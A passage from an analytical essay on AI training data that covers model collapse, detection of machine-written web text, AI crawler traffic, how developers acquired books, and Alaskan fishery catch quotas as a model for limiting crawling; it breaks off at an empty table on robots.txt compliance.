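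This is reassuring only up to a point, because the example assumes that a model reproduces the mix of subjects in its training text apart from chance errors, and models also have consistent biases. Suppose each model writes about the rare subject half as often as its training text did, and that new human pages keep arriving. If half of the new text is machine-written, the subject's share settles at 0.67 percent instead of 1 percent. If nine-tenths is machine-written, it settles at 0.18 percent. Collecting more pages in the same proportions does not help, because every batch contains the same bias. Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), prove a similar result for simplified models, where as little as 1 percent synthetic data can stop a larger training set from improving the model.

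Researchers have used "collapse" for both outcomes, and much of the dispute is about what the word means. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) counts eight definitions in the literature and argues that the catastrophic versions depend on conditions that developers don't create in practice. A model that stops improving is still a loss to its developer, but that is much less severe than a model whose output degenerates into lists of jackrabbits. An archive of old text would not prevent the curse of precision that Dai and colleagues predict, because that affects what people write themselves.

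In the example, if a developer removes four out of five machine-written pages from the mix that is half machine-written, the rare subject recovers to 0.91 percent. This filtering requires a way to tell machine-written pages from human-written ones.

### How much new text machines write

Estimates of the machine-written share of the web range from a few percent to three-quarters, largely because they count different things. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-engine tools, ran a detector on 900,000 English pages that it first found in April 2025. It detected some AI text in 74 percent of them, but only 2.5 percent looked entirely machine-written. Graphite, a marketing firm, examined 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and reported in 2025 that machine-written articles had overtaken human-written ones in November 2024. It found that their share then levelled off at around half, and that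 they seldom appear in Google's results, so many may have few readers.

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, got a much lower figure for a site with editors. They set their detectors to wrongly flag only 1 percent of articles from before ChatGPT. The detectors then flagged over 5 percent of new English articles in August 2024, and false alarms can account for at most about a fifth of those.

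Graphite reports that its detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6 percent of articles that Graphite had generated with an OpenAI model. At those rates, a measured AI share of 50 percent means a true share of 48 percent. But people who publish AI text often edit it or use a model that the detector's makers never tested. If the detector catches only 70 percent of such text, a measured share of 50 percent means a true share of 70 percent. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* notes that detectors in general often do badly on output from unfamiliar models and on altered content, and that people can remove the labels some AI companies attach, sometimes just by taking a screenshot.

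False alarms do more harm to human writers. If only 1 percent of a collection is machine-written, as might be true of a carefully edited archive, a detector with a 4.2 percent false-alarm rate would flag about four human-written pages for every machine-written one. A developer who trusted it would throw out good text. Some writers are also flagged more often than others. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors flagged, on average, about 61 percent of English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Detectors have changed since then, but a filter with that fault would remove the kind of writing that a web-wide collection is supposed to preserve.

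Researchers can estimate how widely models are used in writing by counting words, without judging individual pages. Some words, such as "delve", suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release, and the size of the increase gives a minimum estimate of the share of texts that a model helped write or edit. Kobak and colleagues used this method to estimate that models were used in at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts in 2024. Developers can't use it to decide which abstracts to leave out of training data, and it becomes less reliable as people adopt these words and newer models use them less.

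Sampling from Common Crawl also biases the count. Many news publishers refuse its crawler, as the audits of robots.txt show, so its archive is short of professional human writing. This shortage may explain some of the apparent abundance of machine-written text.

### How large the effects are, and how to find out

With an invented value of b, the stock model cut new publishing by a fifth at a crawling level of 10. New questions on Stack Overflow have fallen about 99 percent since ChatGPT came out, far more than the site's earlier decline would predict. The effect on Wikipedia edits was too small to detect in the first years. Nobody has a figure for news publishers' output, only a fairly solid one for visits to their sites. A single b for the whole web would be meaningless, and a site seems most exposed when it answers short questions for people who don't care who answers them.

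An experiment on output would need to run longer than Agarwal and Sen's and randomise subjects rather than users. Google could switch off its AI summaries for randomly chosen subjects for a year or two, and researchers could count the new articles and posts on sites that cover those subjects, and how many of the sites close. Switching summaries off site by site wouldn't work, because Google would summarise a competitor's page instead. Google has little reason to volunteer, but a regulator considering rules on AI summaries could ask it to run the experiment.

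To separate the effect of copying Stack Overflow's posts from the effect of chatbots answering questions in its place, a developer could train two versions of a model, one with the posts and one without, and compare how well they answer programmers' real questions. If the version without the posts does nearly as well, restrictions on copying would not have saved the site. For Wikipedia, a study would need to track the number of new editors on each article for at least five years and compare subjects that chatbots handle well with subjects they handle badly.

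The effect on quality is the easiest to test because Common Crawl has snapshots from before ChatGPT and from 2026. A laboratory could filter both in the same way, train the same model on equal amounts of each, and test the results on new human writing that has never been online, especially on rare subjects. If the model trained on recent pages does worse, the difference would measure the harm from contamination. Developers could also use it to estimate how much an archive of the older web is worth.

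## Whether AI developers are racing, and for what

An archive of older web text is worth most if good new text is getting scarce, so a developer that expected scarcity would copy as much as it could while the text was still available. The signs of a fishing derby are that boats hurry, duplicate one another's work and carry more capacity than the catch needs. AI developers do some of this, but often for reasons largely unrelated to running out of web pages.

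### Repeated fetching

Most public figures on crawling come from companies that sell protection against bots or ways of charging them. These companies see traffic that few others can, but they also win customers when site owners are alarmed. 51Degrees, which sells software for identifying visiting devices, found that visits by AI harvesting bots rose more than 60 percent in a year (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*). Cloudflare's figures suggest a smaller share of traffic than the 13 percent in that title. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) uses them to put AI bots at 6.3 percent of classified requests, with another 4 percent from crawlers, such as Google's, that serve both search and AI products.

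Request counts are only indirect evidence of duplication. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days. The data come from ScalePost, which helps publishers track their visibility in AI products. A billion requests spread evenly over 50 properties is about 670,000 a day for each property, or 170,000 from each company. Few publishers add or change that many pages in a day, so the crawlers are almost certainly returning to pages they already have, and the four companies are collecting much the same material.

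Some of the repetition arises because chatbots reuse a fetched page for only 10 to 15 minutes. Suppose people ask four AI systems about the same news article all day, and each system keeps its copy for 15 minutes. Each system may fetch the article 96 times, for a total of 384, though the publisher perhaps edited it twice. A single copy shared by all four and refreshed just as often would need only 96 fetches. This is duplicated effort but not a derby, because the last system to fetch the article gets the same text as the first.

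Spending on ways around publishers' defences looks more like a race. TollBit (2026), which sells publishers a paywall for bots, reports that advanced scraping services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages. It estimates that data collection for a consumer AI product probably costs the developer tens of millions of dollars a year. At the top price, fetching 2.2 billion pages, the number in Common Crawl's November snapshot, would cost about $50 million, and ten developers buying separately would pay about $500 million for the same collection. Most pages have weak defences and cost far less to fetch. But when a site buys better bot detection and scrapers buy a better way past it, both sides have spent money without gaining an advantage.

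### Training or grounding

If developers were rushing to copy the web before it closed, most of the growth in crawling should be for training, because stockpiled copies are of little use for grounding. Cloudflare sorts crawlers by purpose, and TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) compares the third quarters of two years.

| Purpose of the crawler | Share of AI crawling, Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
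|---|---|---|
| Training | 40.8% | 47.6% |
| Mixed, such as Googlebot | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| Search | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| Fetching a page for a user | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Undeclared | 0.5% | 1.6% |

Training now accounts for a larger share of AI crawling than before. But some crawlers are mixed, collecting for both training and search, so the change may partly reflect companies separating their crawlers by purpose more clearly. Excluding mixed crawlers, training's share fell from 92 percent to 78 percent, while the combined share of search and fetching for users rose from 7 percent to nearly 20 percent.

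Cloudflare's summaries of crawler traffic are hard to reconcile. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that training rose from 22 percent of crawler requests in spring 2025 to 52 percent in June 2026. An earlier Cloudflare post, *The crawl-to-click gap*, put training at nearly 80 percent in mid-2025. The treatment of mixed crawlers probably explains part of the difference. A steep rise in training also helps Cloudflare sell its tools for blocking crawlers and licensing content.

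As a rough estimate, if total AI crawling grew by 60 percent over the year, as 51Degrees found on a different set of sites, Cloudflare's shares imply that training accounted for about three-fifths of the growth and search and user requests for a quarter. Other measurements attribute more of the growth to grounding. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, saw traffic from training crawlers more than double in 2025, while traffic from scrapers collecting for immediate use grew sevenfold. The scrapers then made up 32 percent of AI traffic, so they supplied more than 40 percent of its growth. Nearly all of that traffic went to shops, streaming and media services, and travel companies.

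Publishers that use TollBit, by contrast, saw training crawls of their sites fall by about 15 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while fetches to answer questions rose 33 percent and crawling for AI search indexes rose 59 percent, Digiday reports. For news, grounding therefore seems to explain all the growth, which makes sense because news goes out of date quickly.

The crawling counts provide a weak test of whether developers rushed to copy sites before Cloudflare introduced new rules for AI bots in September 2026. Developers that saw the rules coming had a reason to do so, but the share of crawling done for training fell that quarter, from 49.9 to 47.6 percent. A two-week burst could disappear in a quarterly average, so daily counts for the affected sites would be a much better test.

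Site owners often judge crawlers by how many pages they take for each visitor they send back. Cloudflare put Anthropic's ratio at 286,000 pages per visitor in January 2025 and 38,000 that July. TechnologyChecker has figures for 2026.

| Company | Pages crawled per visitor sent, Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,143 | 988 |
| OpenAI | 870 | 309 |
| Perplexity | 153 | 1,083 |
| Microsoft | 33 | 37 |
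| Google | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Anthropic's ratio fell partly because its chatbot began to send noticeable numbers of visitors, so its crawlers didn't necessarily slow down by the same proportion. The ratios also overstate the imbalance, because visits from phone apps often arrive without a record of their source. They indicate how little a site gets in return for serving a crawler, which may lead its owner to close it to crawlers, but they can't show whether developers are rushing to crawl.

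Amazon's and Meta's AI bots made the most visits to websites in the year to 29 May 2026 (Brooker 2026, *Amazon and Meta AI bots account for most website visits*), so the busiest crawlers don't all belong to the companies with the best-known chatbots. This may be partly because a company without a search engine's index has more to fetch.

### How Anthropic and Meta got their books

Developers' motives are clearer for books, because authors sued and the courts made internal messages public. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling on Anthropic, which later settled, describes how the company acquired pirated books. Early in 2021, the year the company started, a co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of about 197,000 pirated books. That June he took at least five million copies from Library Genesis, or LibGen, a pirate library, and in July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million from another.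 It could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog".

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He wrote to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. Anthropic then bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It also kept its pirated files after deciding not to train on some of them.

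Meta tried harder to buy licences. Judge Vince Chhabria's ruling in the case that authors brought against Meta, also from June 2025, describes managers discussing spending up to $100 million on them. They found that publishers often could not sell the right to train on a book, because the author held it. In spring 2023, after staff took the question to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta dropped the attempt and used LibGen.

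The messages from Meta show both haste and a wish to save money. Alex Reisner's *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (The Atlantic, 2025) quotes a senior manager complaining that licensors "take like 4+ weeks to deliver data". An engineering director worried that licensing even one book would weaken the company's claim that training was fair use. Another internal document called LibGen essential for matching the best models and cited word of mouth that OpenAI and Mistral were using it.

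So Meta did race, but nothing in the documents suggests that it feared the books would run out. LibGen's files were on many computers around the world, and printed books were on sale throughout. If Meta had waited a month, it would have lost time against competing models, but the same books would still have been available. A guaranteed share of the catch lets a skipper in a fishing derby wait, but a guaranteed right to the books would have given Meta no reason to wait, because its rivals were improving their models.

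### Exclusive access

Exclusive contracts could make developers race directly for text. Text is non-rival, but if its owner sells it to only one developer, the others lose access to it, just as a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others.

Suppose ten developers would each pay $1 million for an archive. The owner can earn $10 million by selling to all of them, so a developer that wants exclusive access has to offer more than that. Since using the archive is worth only $1 million to the developer, it would do so only if keeping the archive from its nine rivals were worth over $9 million. This helps explain why image libraries such as Shutterstock have sold the same collection to several AI companies. Exclusivity makes more sense when there are only two or three serious buyers, or when one archive would give a product an obvious lead.

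Access can become exclusive even without an exclusive contract. In July 2024, a few months after Google agreed to pay for Reddit's posts, 404 Media reported that other search engines could no longer show new results from Reddit. Reddit denied that the deal was the cause and said it blocked companies that would not make promises about AI use. A search company therefore needed an agreement with Reddit to show its recent posts.

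Google also gets access because its main crawler collects pages for both search and AI features, and site owners who depend on search visitors can't easily refuse it. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google therefore sees about twice as much information as other leading AI companies. Blocking crawlers by name widens that lead, because owners mostly block Google's rivals. The result is closer to one company having lasting privileged access than to an open race.

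### Whether public text still limits AI

In 2024 many people expected developers to run out of text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI estimated the useful stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. They forecast that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. Their 2022 working paper had forecast that high-quality text would run short by 2026. Fortune (2024) reports that the date moved later partly because developers had learned to train on the same sources several times.

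The date when the largest training sets match the estimated stock depends mostly on how fast they grow. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. If the largest training sets double every year, they will reach 300 trillion in a little over four years, in 2028. A stock three times as large would delay the date by only about 19 months.

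By the same arithmetic, site closures have little effect on the quantity of text available. In the 2024 audit, robots.txt files had come to restrict about 5 percent of the tokens in three large collections. Losing 5 percent of the stock would bring the date forward by less than a month, and losing a quarter by five months. A developer that needs bulk text therefore has little reason to rush to copy sites before they close. It has more reason to hurry if it wants particular sites, such as the news publishers that refuse crawlers most often.

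In August 2024, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch, added images, video and audio to Epoch's earlier estimates of text and allowed for training on the same data more than once. They estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. Electricity and chips would probably limit training before data did, unless the amount of data was near the bottom of that range.

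Developers have also found substitutes. Besides licensing archives and paying experts to write new material, they train on text that models write. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) gives the mix for a small model: 40 percent synthetic text, 15 percent web pages that a model had rewritten, 15 percent filtered web pages, 20 percent code, and 10 percent acquired material such as books and academic papers. The synthetic text still began with passages from human sources, so one good web page can now supply many training documents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. This works better for mathematics and code than for history or local news, because it needs problems with checkable answers.

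### What a falling loss shows

OpenAI's data from November 2026 show that a shortage of text has not stopped progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's base models, a measure of how well they predict unseen text. A base model has finished pretraining, the stage when it learns to predict text, and has had no further training. To calculate loss, a researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and lower scores are better.

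Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The probability that models gave a typical correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and 17 percent a year afterwards.

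The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the scores don't directly measure how well the models predict text from the open web. A model could become much better at predicting private code without improving on regional dialects or rare subjects, the areas most likely to suffer as sites close or fill with machine-written pages. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, suggests that some gains in pretraining come from working out how much code to put in the training mix. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that the test sample was small, and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, which may have affected the earlier scores.

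Other explanations do not depend on new text. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of delayed research along with much more computing power. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published a similar curve for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which loss also falls. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in models' abilities.

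On the flat part of OpenAI's curve, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they came out almost three years apart. The later model could do far more because OpenAI had improved the training that follows pretraining. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't capture this later training. Since OpenAI's models improved greatly without getting much better at predicting this text, more web text was probably not what they most needed.

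### What developers still compete for

Developers no longer compete mainly for bulk public text, but they still compete for some kinds of data, such as fresh news and paywalled archives. For news, they compete mostly by constantly refetching pages, and every system that can reach a page gets its text. Paywalled archives hold text that developers can't replace with generated text, and the archives' owners can refuse one company and sell to another. A developer that gets a contract early may have better answers for a while, though most owners would rather have several customers.

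With video, developers are closer to racing to copy data before access closes. Metz, Kang and colleagues (2024), in The New York Times's *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I.*, report that OpenAI transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos when it was short of text. They add that some people at Google, which owns YouTube, knew but did not intervene, partly because Google had also used transcripts of its users' videos. Google can tighten YouTube's defences at any time and keep its own access. This gives other developers a reason to copy videos early that doesn't apply to ordinary web pages, which thousands of separate owners control.

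Companies also scrape one another's products. Rijo (2026) reports in *Seven of ten spots turn over* that ChatGPT has entered a ranking of scraping targets by Decodo, which sells scraping tools. ChatGPT's answers are useful to competitors training cheaper models and to marketers checking what it tells people about their brands.

User conversations are the most exclusive of these materials, because crawlers cannot reach the records that a chatbot's developer keeps. In August 2025 Anthropic, which had not trained on consumers' chats by default, announced that it would do so unless people opted out. People have limited time, so one company's gain in users is partly another's loss. Competitors can use up the surplus without depleting anything, as in the version of Gordon's model with a fixed stock of fish. AI companies spend heavily on free services to attract users, but only part of that spending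 is waste, because the services are useful to the people who get them, unlike the extra boats in a fishing derby.

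## What catch quotas did in fisheries

The usual remedy for a race to fish is to give each boat its own share of the catch, and a quota on crawling would borrow that idea. By 2003, governments had tried individual shares in more than a hundred fisheries. The shares have usually slowed the race, but it is much less certain that they left more fish in the sea. Many people also lost a job or a way into the industry because of them.

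### Halibut off Alaska

In the early 1990s regulators set a yearly catch limit for halibut off Alaska but gave no boat a share of it. The fleet took the year's catch in a few days, only four in some areas. Crews crowded the same grounds and lost or abandoned gear. Processing plants received a year's fish almost at once and froze most of it.

In 1995 the regulators introduced individual transferable quotas for each area, and each holder's allowance in pounds rose and fell with the area's limit. The figures below come from the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016), except for the last row, which divides revenue by landings.

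| | Average, 1992–94 | 2007 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of available days on which boats fished | 1% | 77% | 68% |
| Catch limit (million pounds) | 47.1 | 50.2 | 16.0 |
| Landings (million pounds) | 48.2 | 49.3 | 15.8 |
| Revenue (millions of 2010 dollars) | $87 | $223 | $90 |
| Revenue per pound | $1.80 | $4.52 | $5.70 |

The comparison with 2007 is the most useful because boats landed almost the same weight of fish as before the quotas but earned two and a half times as much for it. By 2014 the catch was so small that scarcity alone would have raised the price.

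Part of the gain came from selling fish fresh. Processors sold just under 20 percent of the halibut fresh before the quotas and an average of 48 percent between 1995 and 2014. The fleet also fished for sablefish, which came under individual quotas in the same year, but processors freeze most of that catch for export to Japan. Sablefish prices rose by less, as we would expect if the race had lowered prices mainly by keeping fish out of the fresh market. Halibut boats in British Columbia received individual quotas a few years earlier, and more of their catch also went to the fresh market afterwards.

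This evidence doesn't show how much of the price rise the quotas caused, since demand for fish could have grown anyway. Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski make this point in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota* about all their before-and-after figures, which have no comparison fishery. The fishing season grew from about 1 percent of the available days to 72 percent in the programme's first year, and that change is much harder to explain without the quotas.

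The evidence on safety is thinner. In a focus group of only 18 people, some of them vessel owners, crew members said they felt safer because they could wait out bad weather, sleep more at sea and haul gear less frantically. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health concluded that the quotas had probably reduced some hazards, although people continued to die in the fishery.

By 2014 the number of active halibut boats had fallen by 73 percent, so the programme removed much of the surplus fleet that a derby attracts. An early study of sablefish, cited by the council, found that boats caught fish 1.8 times as efficiently under quotas and their running costs fell from 8 percent of the catch's value to 5 percent.

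### Whether quotas prevent collapse

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, studied catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries around the world, 121 of which had adopted individual transferable quotas or close variants. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was less than a tenth of its highest catch up to then. By that measure, about 27 percent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, and the rate among those with quotas was about half the rate among the others.

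Most quota programmes were in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, and regulators may have chosen fisheries that were already in better shape. Costello and colleagues' first estimate, that quotas cut the chance of collapse by 13.7 percentage points, does not account for this. So they matched quota fisheries with others in the same ecosystem or of the same kind of fish. They also compared each fishery with itself before and after quotas began.

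In the matched comparisons, quota fisheries had a collapse rate about 7 percentage points lower from the start, and the gap widened by about half a point with each year under quotas. Only the widening is good evidence for quotas, since the initial gap could mean that governments had picked healthier fisheries. The collapse rate in other fisheries was rising by about half a point a year, so quotas roughly cancelled the trend. Costello and colleagues calculated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9 percent would have been in collapse in 2003. That estimate assumes quotas would have worked as well under governments far less able to run them.

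Matching fisheries within an ecosystem helps control for differences between regulators, because boats in the same waters often have the same one. But it can't separate the effect of quotas from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. A government that gives out quota shares usually also has to set a scientific catch limit and start checking landings, and either step might prevent a collapse without the shares.

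Collapse is also defined by catch rather than the number of fish in the water, because no worldwide record of fish stocks existed. If a regulator cut the catch limit sharply to let a stock recover, the data could count the fishery as collapsed while the stock was growing.

### Whether seasons lengthen

*Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) covers 39 federally managed US fisheries with catch shares, the American term for individual quotas and similar rights held by groups. Together the fisheries were worth $402 million, according to KPBS (2017). The study used monthly landings to measure how each fleet spread its catch over the year, and compared each fishery with a similar one that had no catch shares.

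Suppose a fleet needed two months to land most of its catch before quotas and five months afterwards, while the control fleet went from four months to five. The quota fleet's season grew by three months, but the control's grew by one, perhaps because fuel became cheaper, so the estimated effect of quotas is two months. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between the fisheries, such as one always having a shorter season, as long as those differences would have stayed the same without quotas.

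Birkenbach and colleagues found that seasons lengthened under catch shares. In fisheries with several species, though, some fleets caught the minor species faster to leave time for careful fishing of the valuable ones. The study left out state fisheries, such as Alaskan salmon, and fisheries without monthly records, such as Alaskan crab.

Comparing quota fisheries with control fisheries can still mislead in two ways. First, regulators may bring in quotas where the race to fish is worst and seasons have the most room to lengthen, so a control with a milder race would be a poor match. Second, the reform may affect the control. If boats that leave a quota fishery crowd into the control fishery and shorten its season, the quotas will look more effective than they were. There is some evidence from New England that boats do move in this way.

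### What the limit does and what the shares do

A total catch limit sets how many fish can be caught, while individual shares of that limit determine who catches them and how fast. If the limit is too high, fishers can therefore slowly deplete a stock even when they aren't racing each other.

*Ecological indicators display reduced variation in North American catch share fisheries* (Essington, 2009) examined 15 catch share programmes in North America, where catch limits were already common. It looked at fish populations, landings, discards, compliance with quotas and the use of gear that damages the seabed. According to *Catch Shares Improve Consistency, Not Health, of Fisheries* (2009), a summary by the study's funder, the Lenfest Ocean Program, the averages barely changed after catch shares were introduced, but the measures varied less from year to year.

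Steadier catches could explain some of the difference that Costello and colleagues found. If a fishery's annual catch averages 40 percent of its record and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, it will fall below 10 percent of the record, and so count as collapsed, in about one year in 44. With the same average and a standard deviation of 10 points, that will happen in about one year in 740.

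Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) found that individual shares of the catch kept catches closer to the limit than a single limit for the whole fleet did, but they found no evidence that fish populations grew in response to either. This gives little support to the idea that a catch limit rebuilds stocks by itself. The most likely explanation is that a limit protects fish only if regulators set it low enough, so an average over good and bad limits can show no effect.

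Before quotas began in 1995, the halibut fleet slightly exceeded its catch limit. Afterwards it stayed under the limit every year. Regulators still had to cut the limit from 59 million pounds in 2003 to 16 million in 2014, and biologists found no direct link between the quotas and the size of the stock. But the quotas did let regulators reduce the catch by almost three-quarters without starting another race to fish.

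### Giving out the first shares

Regulators usually give the first shares free to existing vessel owners, based on their past catch. The Congressional Research Service notes that these allocation decisions are controversial. In Alaska, people qualified if they had owned or leased a boat that landed halibut between 1988 and 1990, and the size of their share depended on their landings in their best five years from 1984 to 1990. Crew members who had not owned or leased a boat received no shares.

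This rule rewards past racing and gives skippers a reason to race harder if they see the reform coming. In the invented derby used earlier to explain fleet size, a boat spends $2,000 to land 2 tonnes of fish worth $2,000, and a tonne of quota later leases for about $667 a year. If skippers knew that this season's catch would fix their shares, each tonne would also bring in about $667 a year from then on. Counting only the first three years of leases, a tonne would be worth $3,000 instead of $1,000. The fishery could then attract 144 boats, although 16 could do the work.

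The Alaskan council chose 1990 as its cut-off partly to avoid this. It settled on quotas in December 1991, so nobody could gain a share by fishing more after that. Anyone who started between 1991 and 1994 therefore received no share when the quotas began. Some of the people left out sued, and an appeals court ruled for the government. The court accepted the cut-off as a reasonable way to discourage speculative investment, and it accepted the decision to favour vessel owners because working out each crew member's share would have been impractical. Officials had turned down about 1,800 claims for shares, in whole or in part, and only 191 people used the government's appeals process.

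### Fewer boats and fewer jobs

Because the council spread the first shares widely, many were tiny. In 92 percent of cases a halibut holder received less than a quarter of one percent of an area's quota, which for some was too little to justify a trip. Many sold, and the number of holders fell from 4,534 in 1995 to 2,522 in 2014.

The council limited this by capping how much quota one person could hold, at half a percent of the total in the Gulf of Alaska, and by restricting sales between owners of small and large boats. Boats under 35 feet still made up about 35 percent of the fleet under quotas, compared with 38 percent before. These rules kept a variety of boats fishing but also prevented some of the savings a smaller fleet could have made.

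Crew lost the most work. Szymkowiak and colleagues cite an estimate that several thousand jobs disappeared, although nobody kept records of crew numbers. Participants in their focus group said boat owners could now bargain crew down to a smaller share of the catch's value, but that crew who kept their jobs generally earned more, and more predictably.

The move to fresh fish hurt some processors and remote villages. Large freezers no longer gave a plant an advantage, and 90 percent of the processors that handled halibut or sablefish before 1995 have since left both fisheries. That figure is rough, because the data count a firm that opened a plant in a different port as a new processor. Fresh fish also has to leave port quickly, and villages without a road or commercial flights went from handling about a quarter of halibut landings to almost none by the late 2000s.

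People who own none of the quota now do more of the fishing. Many original owners stay ashore and hire a skipper, and hired skippers' share of the halibut catch rose from 13 percent in 1995 to 38 percent in 2014. As the theory of quotas predicts, quota holders take much of the money from the fish, typically 50 to 60 percent, and the skipper pays for fuel and crew out of the rest. Newcomers can buy in, and since 2009 they have held most of the halibut quota, but quota prices have risen a lot and the rate of new entry has fallen.

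### Discards and displaced boats

In the Alaskan sablefish fishery, discards of sablefish rose in the years after the reform, and the council suspects that crews were saving their quota for better fish. Discards of other bottom-dwelling species fell from an average of 5,477 tonnes a year to 2,608 tonnes, probably because crews had more time to keep and handle what they caught.

Quotas can reduce discards if discarded fish count against them. When bottom trawlers on the US West Coast moved to individual quotas in 2011, they needed quota to cover the halibut they threw back, which onboard observers recorded. Their halibut discards fell from an average of 319 tonnes a year to 76, the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2017) reports. Over the same period, the accidental catch of Chinook salmon by whiting boats in the programme rose from 5,727 a year to 6,958. The council thinks these boats may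 have run into more salmon while avoiding protected rockfish.

Quotas in one fishery can push boats into others. Szymkowiak and colleagues cite signs that many of Alaska's former halibut and sablefish boats took up other fishing. Cunningham, Bennear and Smith (2016), in *Spillovers in regional fisheries management*, tested for the same shift in New England, where boats joined groups called sectors, each with a share of the catch limit for groundfish such as cod and haddock. Sector members then began landing more fish in the neighbouring Mid-Atlantic region. The increase was in fisheries that used similar gear and caught fish that buyers could easily substitute for groundfish. Those fisheries had their own rules, but fishing pressure still moved into them from New England.

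### A cooperative without individual quotas

In 2002 Alaska began letting salmon fishermen at Chignik, a remote fishery on the Alaska Peninsula, form a voluntary cooperative that shared its profits, so members had no reason to race one another. The state reserved part of the yearly catch for the cooperative and left the rest to independent boats, which kept competing as before.

*Improving Efficiency by Assigning Harvest Rights to Fishery Cooperatives*, by Deacon, Parker and Costello, describes a cooperative that left the fishing to its most efficient members and fished closer to port than the independents did. The other members could stay home and still be paid. In *Reforming Fisheries*, Deacon, Parker and Costello (2013) estimate that the arrangement raised the fishery's rent by at least 33 percent.

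The fishermen chose which group to join, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect who joined. The best skippers have the least reason to join a cooperative that splits its profits evenly. Some independents lost out and went to court. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the cooperative broke a state law requiring permit holders to fish for themselves, and the cooperative closed in 2006. It had ended the race among its members without giving anyone an individual quota, but it failed because the people outside it did not accept how the state had divided the catch.

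### Conditions for success

Nobody has tested one at a time the conditions that a reform needs. The following list is an inference from the cases above.

- Regulators need a known total. Scientists estimated the halibut stock regularly, and the council's shares were percentages of a limit that could move with it.
- Somebody has to be able to count what each boat takes. Halibut buyers record every landing on a ticket, whereas fish thrown overboard escape the count unless an observer or camera is there.
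- The fishers have to be identifiable. Every Alaskan share has a named holder, who answers for any catch above it.
- Outsiders have to be kept out. The United States has controlled fishing within 200 miles of its coast since the 1970s, and Costello and colleagues note that catch shares are easiest to set up in national waters.
- Enough people have to accept the first allocation for it to survive. Alaska's halibut shares withstood a lawsuit, and the Chignik cooperative did not.

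## What rights and limits on crawling have achieved

No crawling scheme now in force limits the total that developers may collect, as Alaska's halibut quotas did for fishers, so none is a quota in the fisheries sense. Website owners and governments have instead tried requests, barriers, prices, lawsuits and an order to one dominant company. As in fisheries, somebody still has to count what developers take, know who they are, keep out those who refuse the terms, and decide who gets paid in a way that most people accept. Even a scheme that meets these conditions may only send developers to another source of the same text, or hold back newcomers while firms with old copies carry on.

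### Whether crawlers obey robots.txt

A refusal in robots.txt works only if the crawler's operator honours it. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested which crawlers comply. In early 2025 they ran four versions of the file on one busy website at their university, Duke, for two weeks each. The original allowed almost everything. The second set a 30-second wait between pages, the third allowed crawlers into only one section of the site, and the fourth banned them from all of it. The two strictest versions exempted eight crawlers, mostly those of search engines such as Google and Bing.

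A banned crawler may still fetch robots.txt, so Kim and colleagues scored each crawler under the ban by the share of its requests that went to that file. A crawler that requested nothing else scored 100 percent. The table shows some of the crawlers' scores.

| Crawler | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
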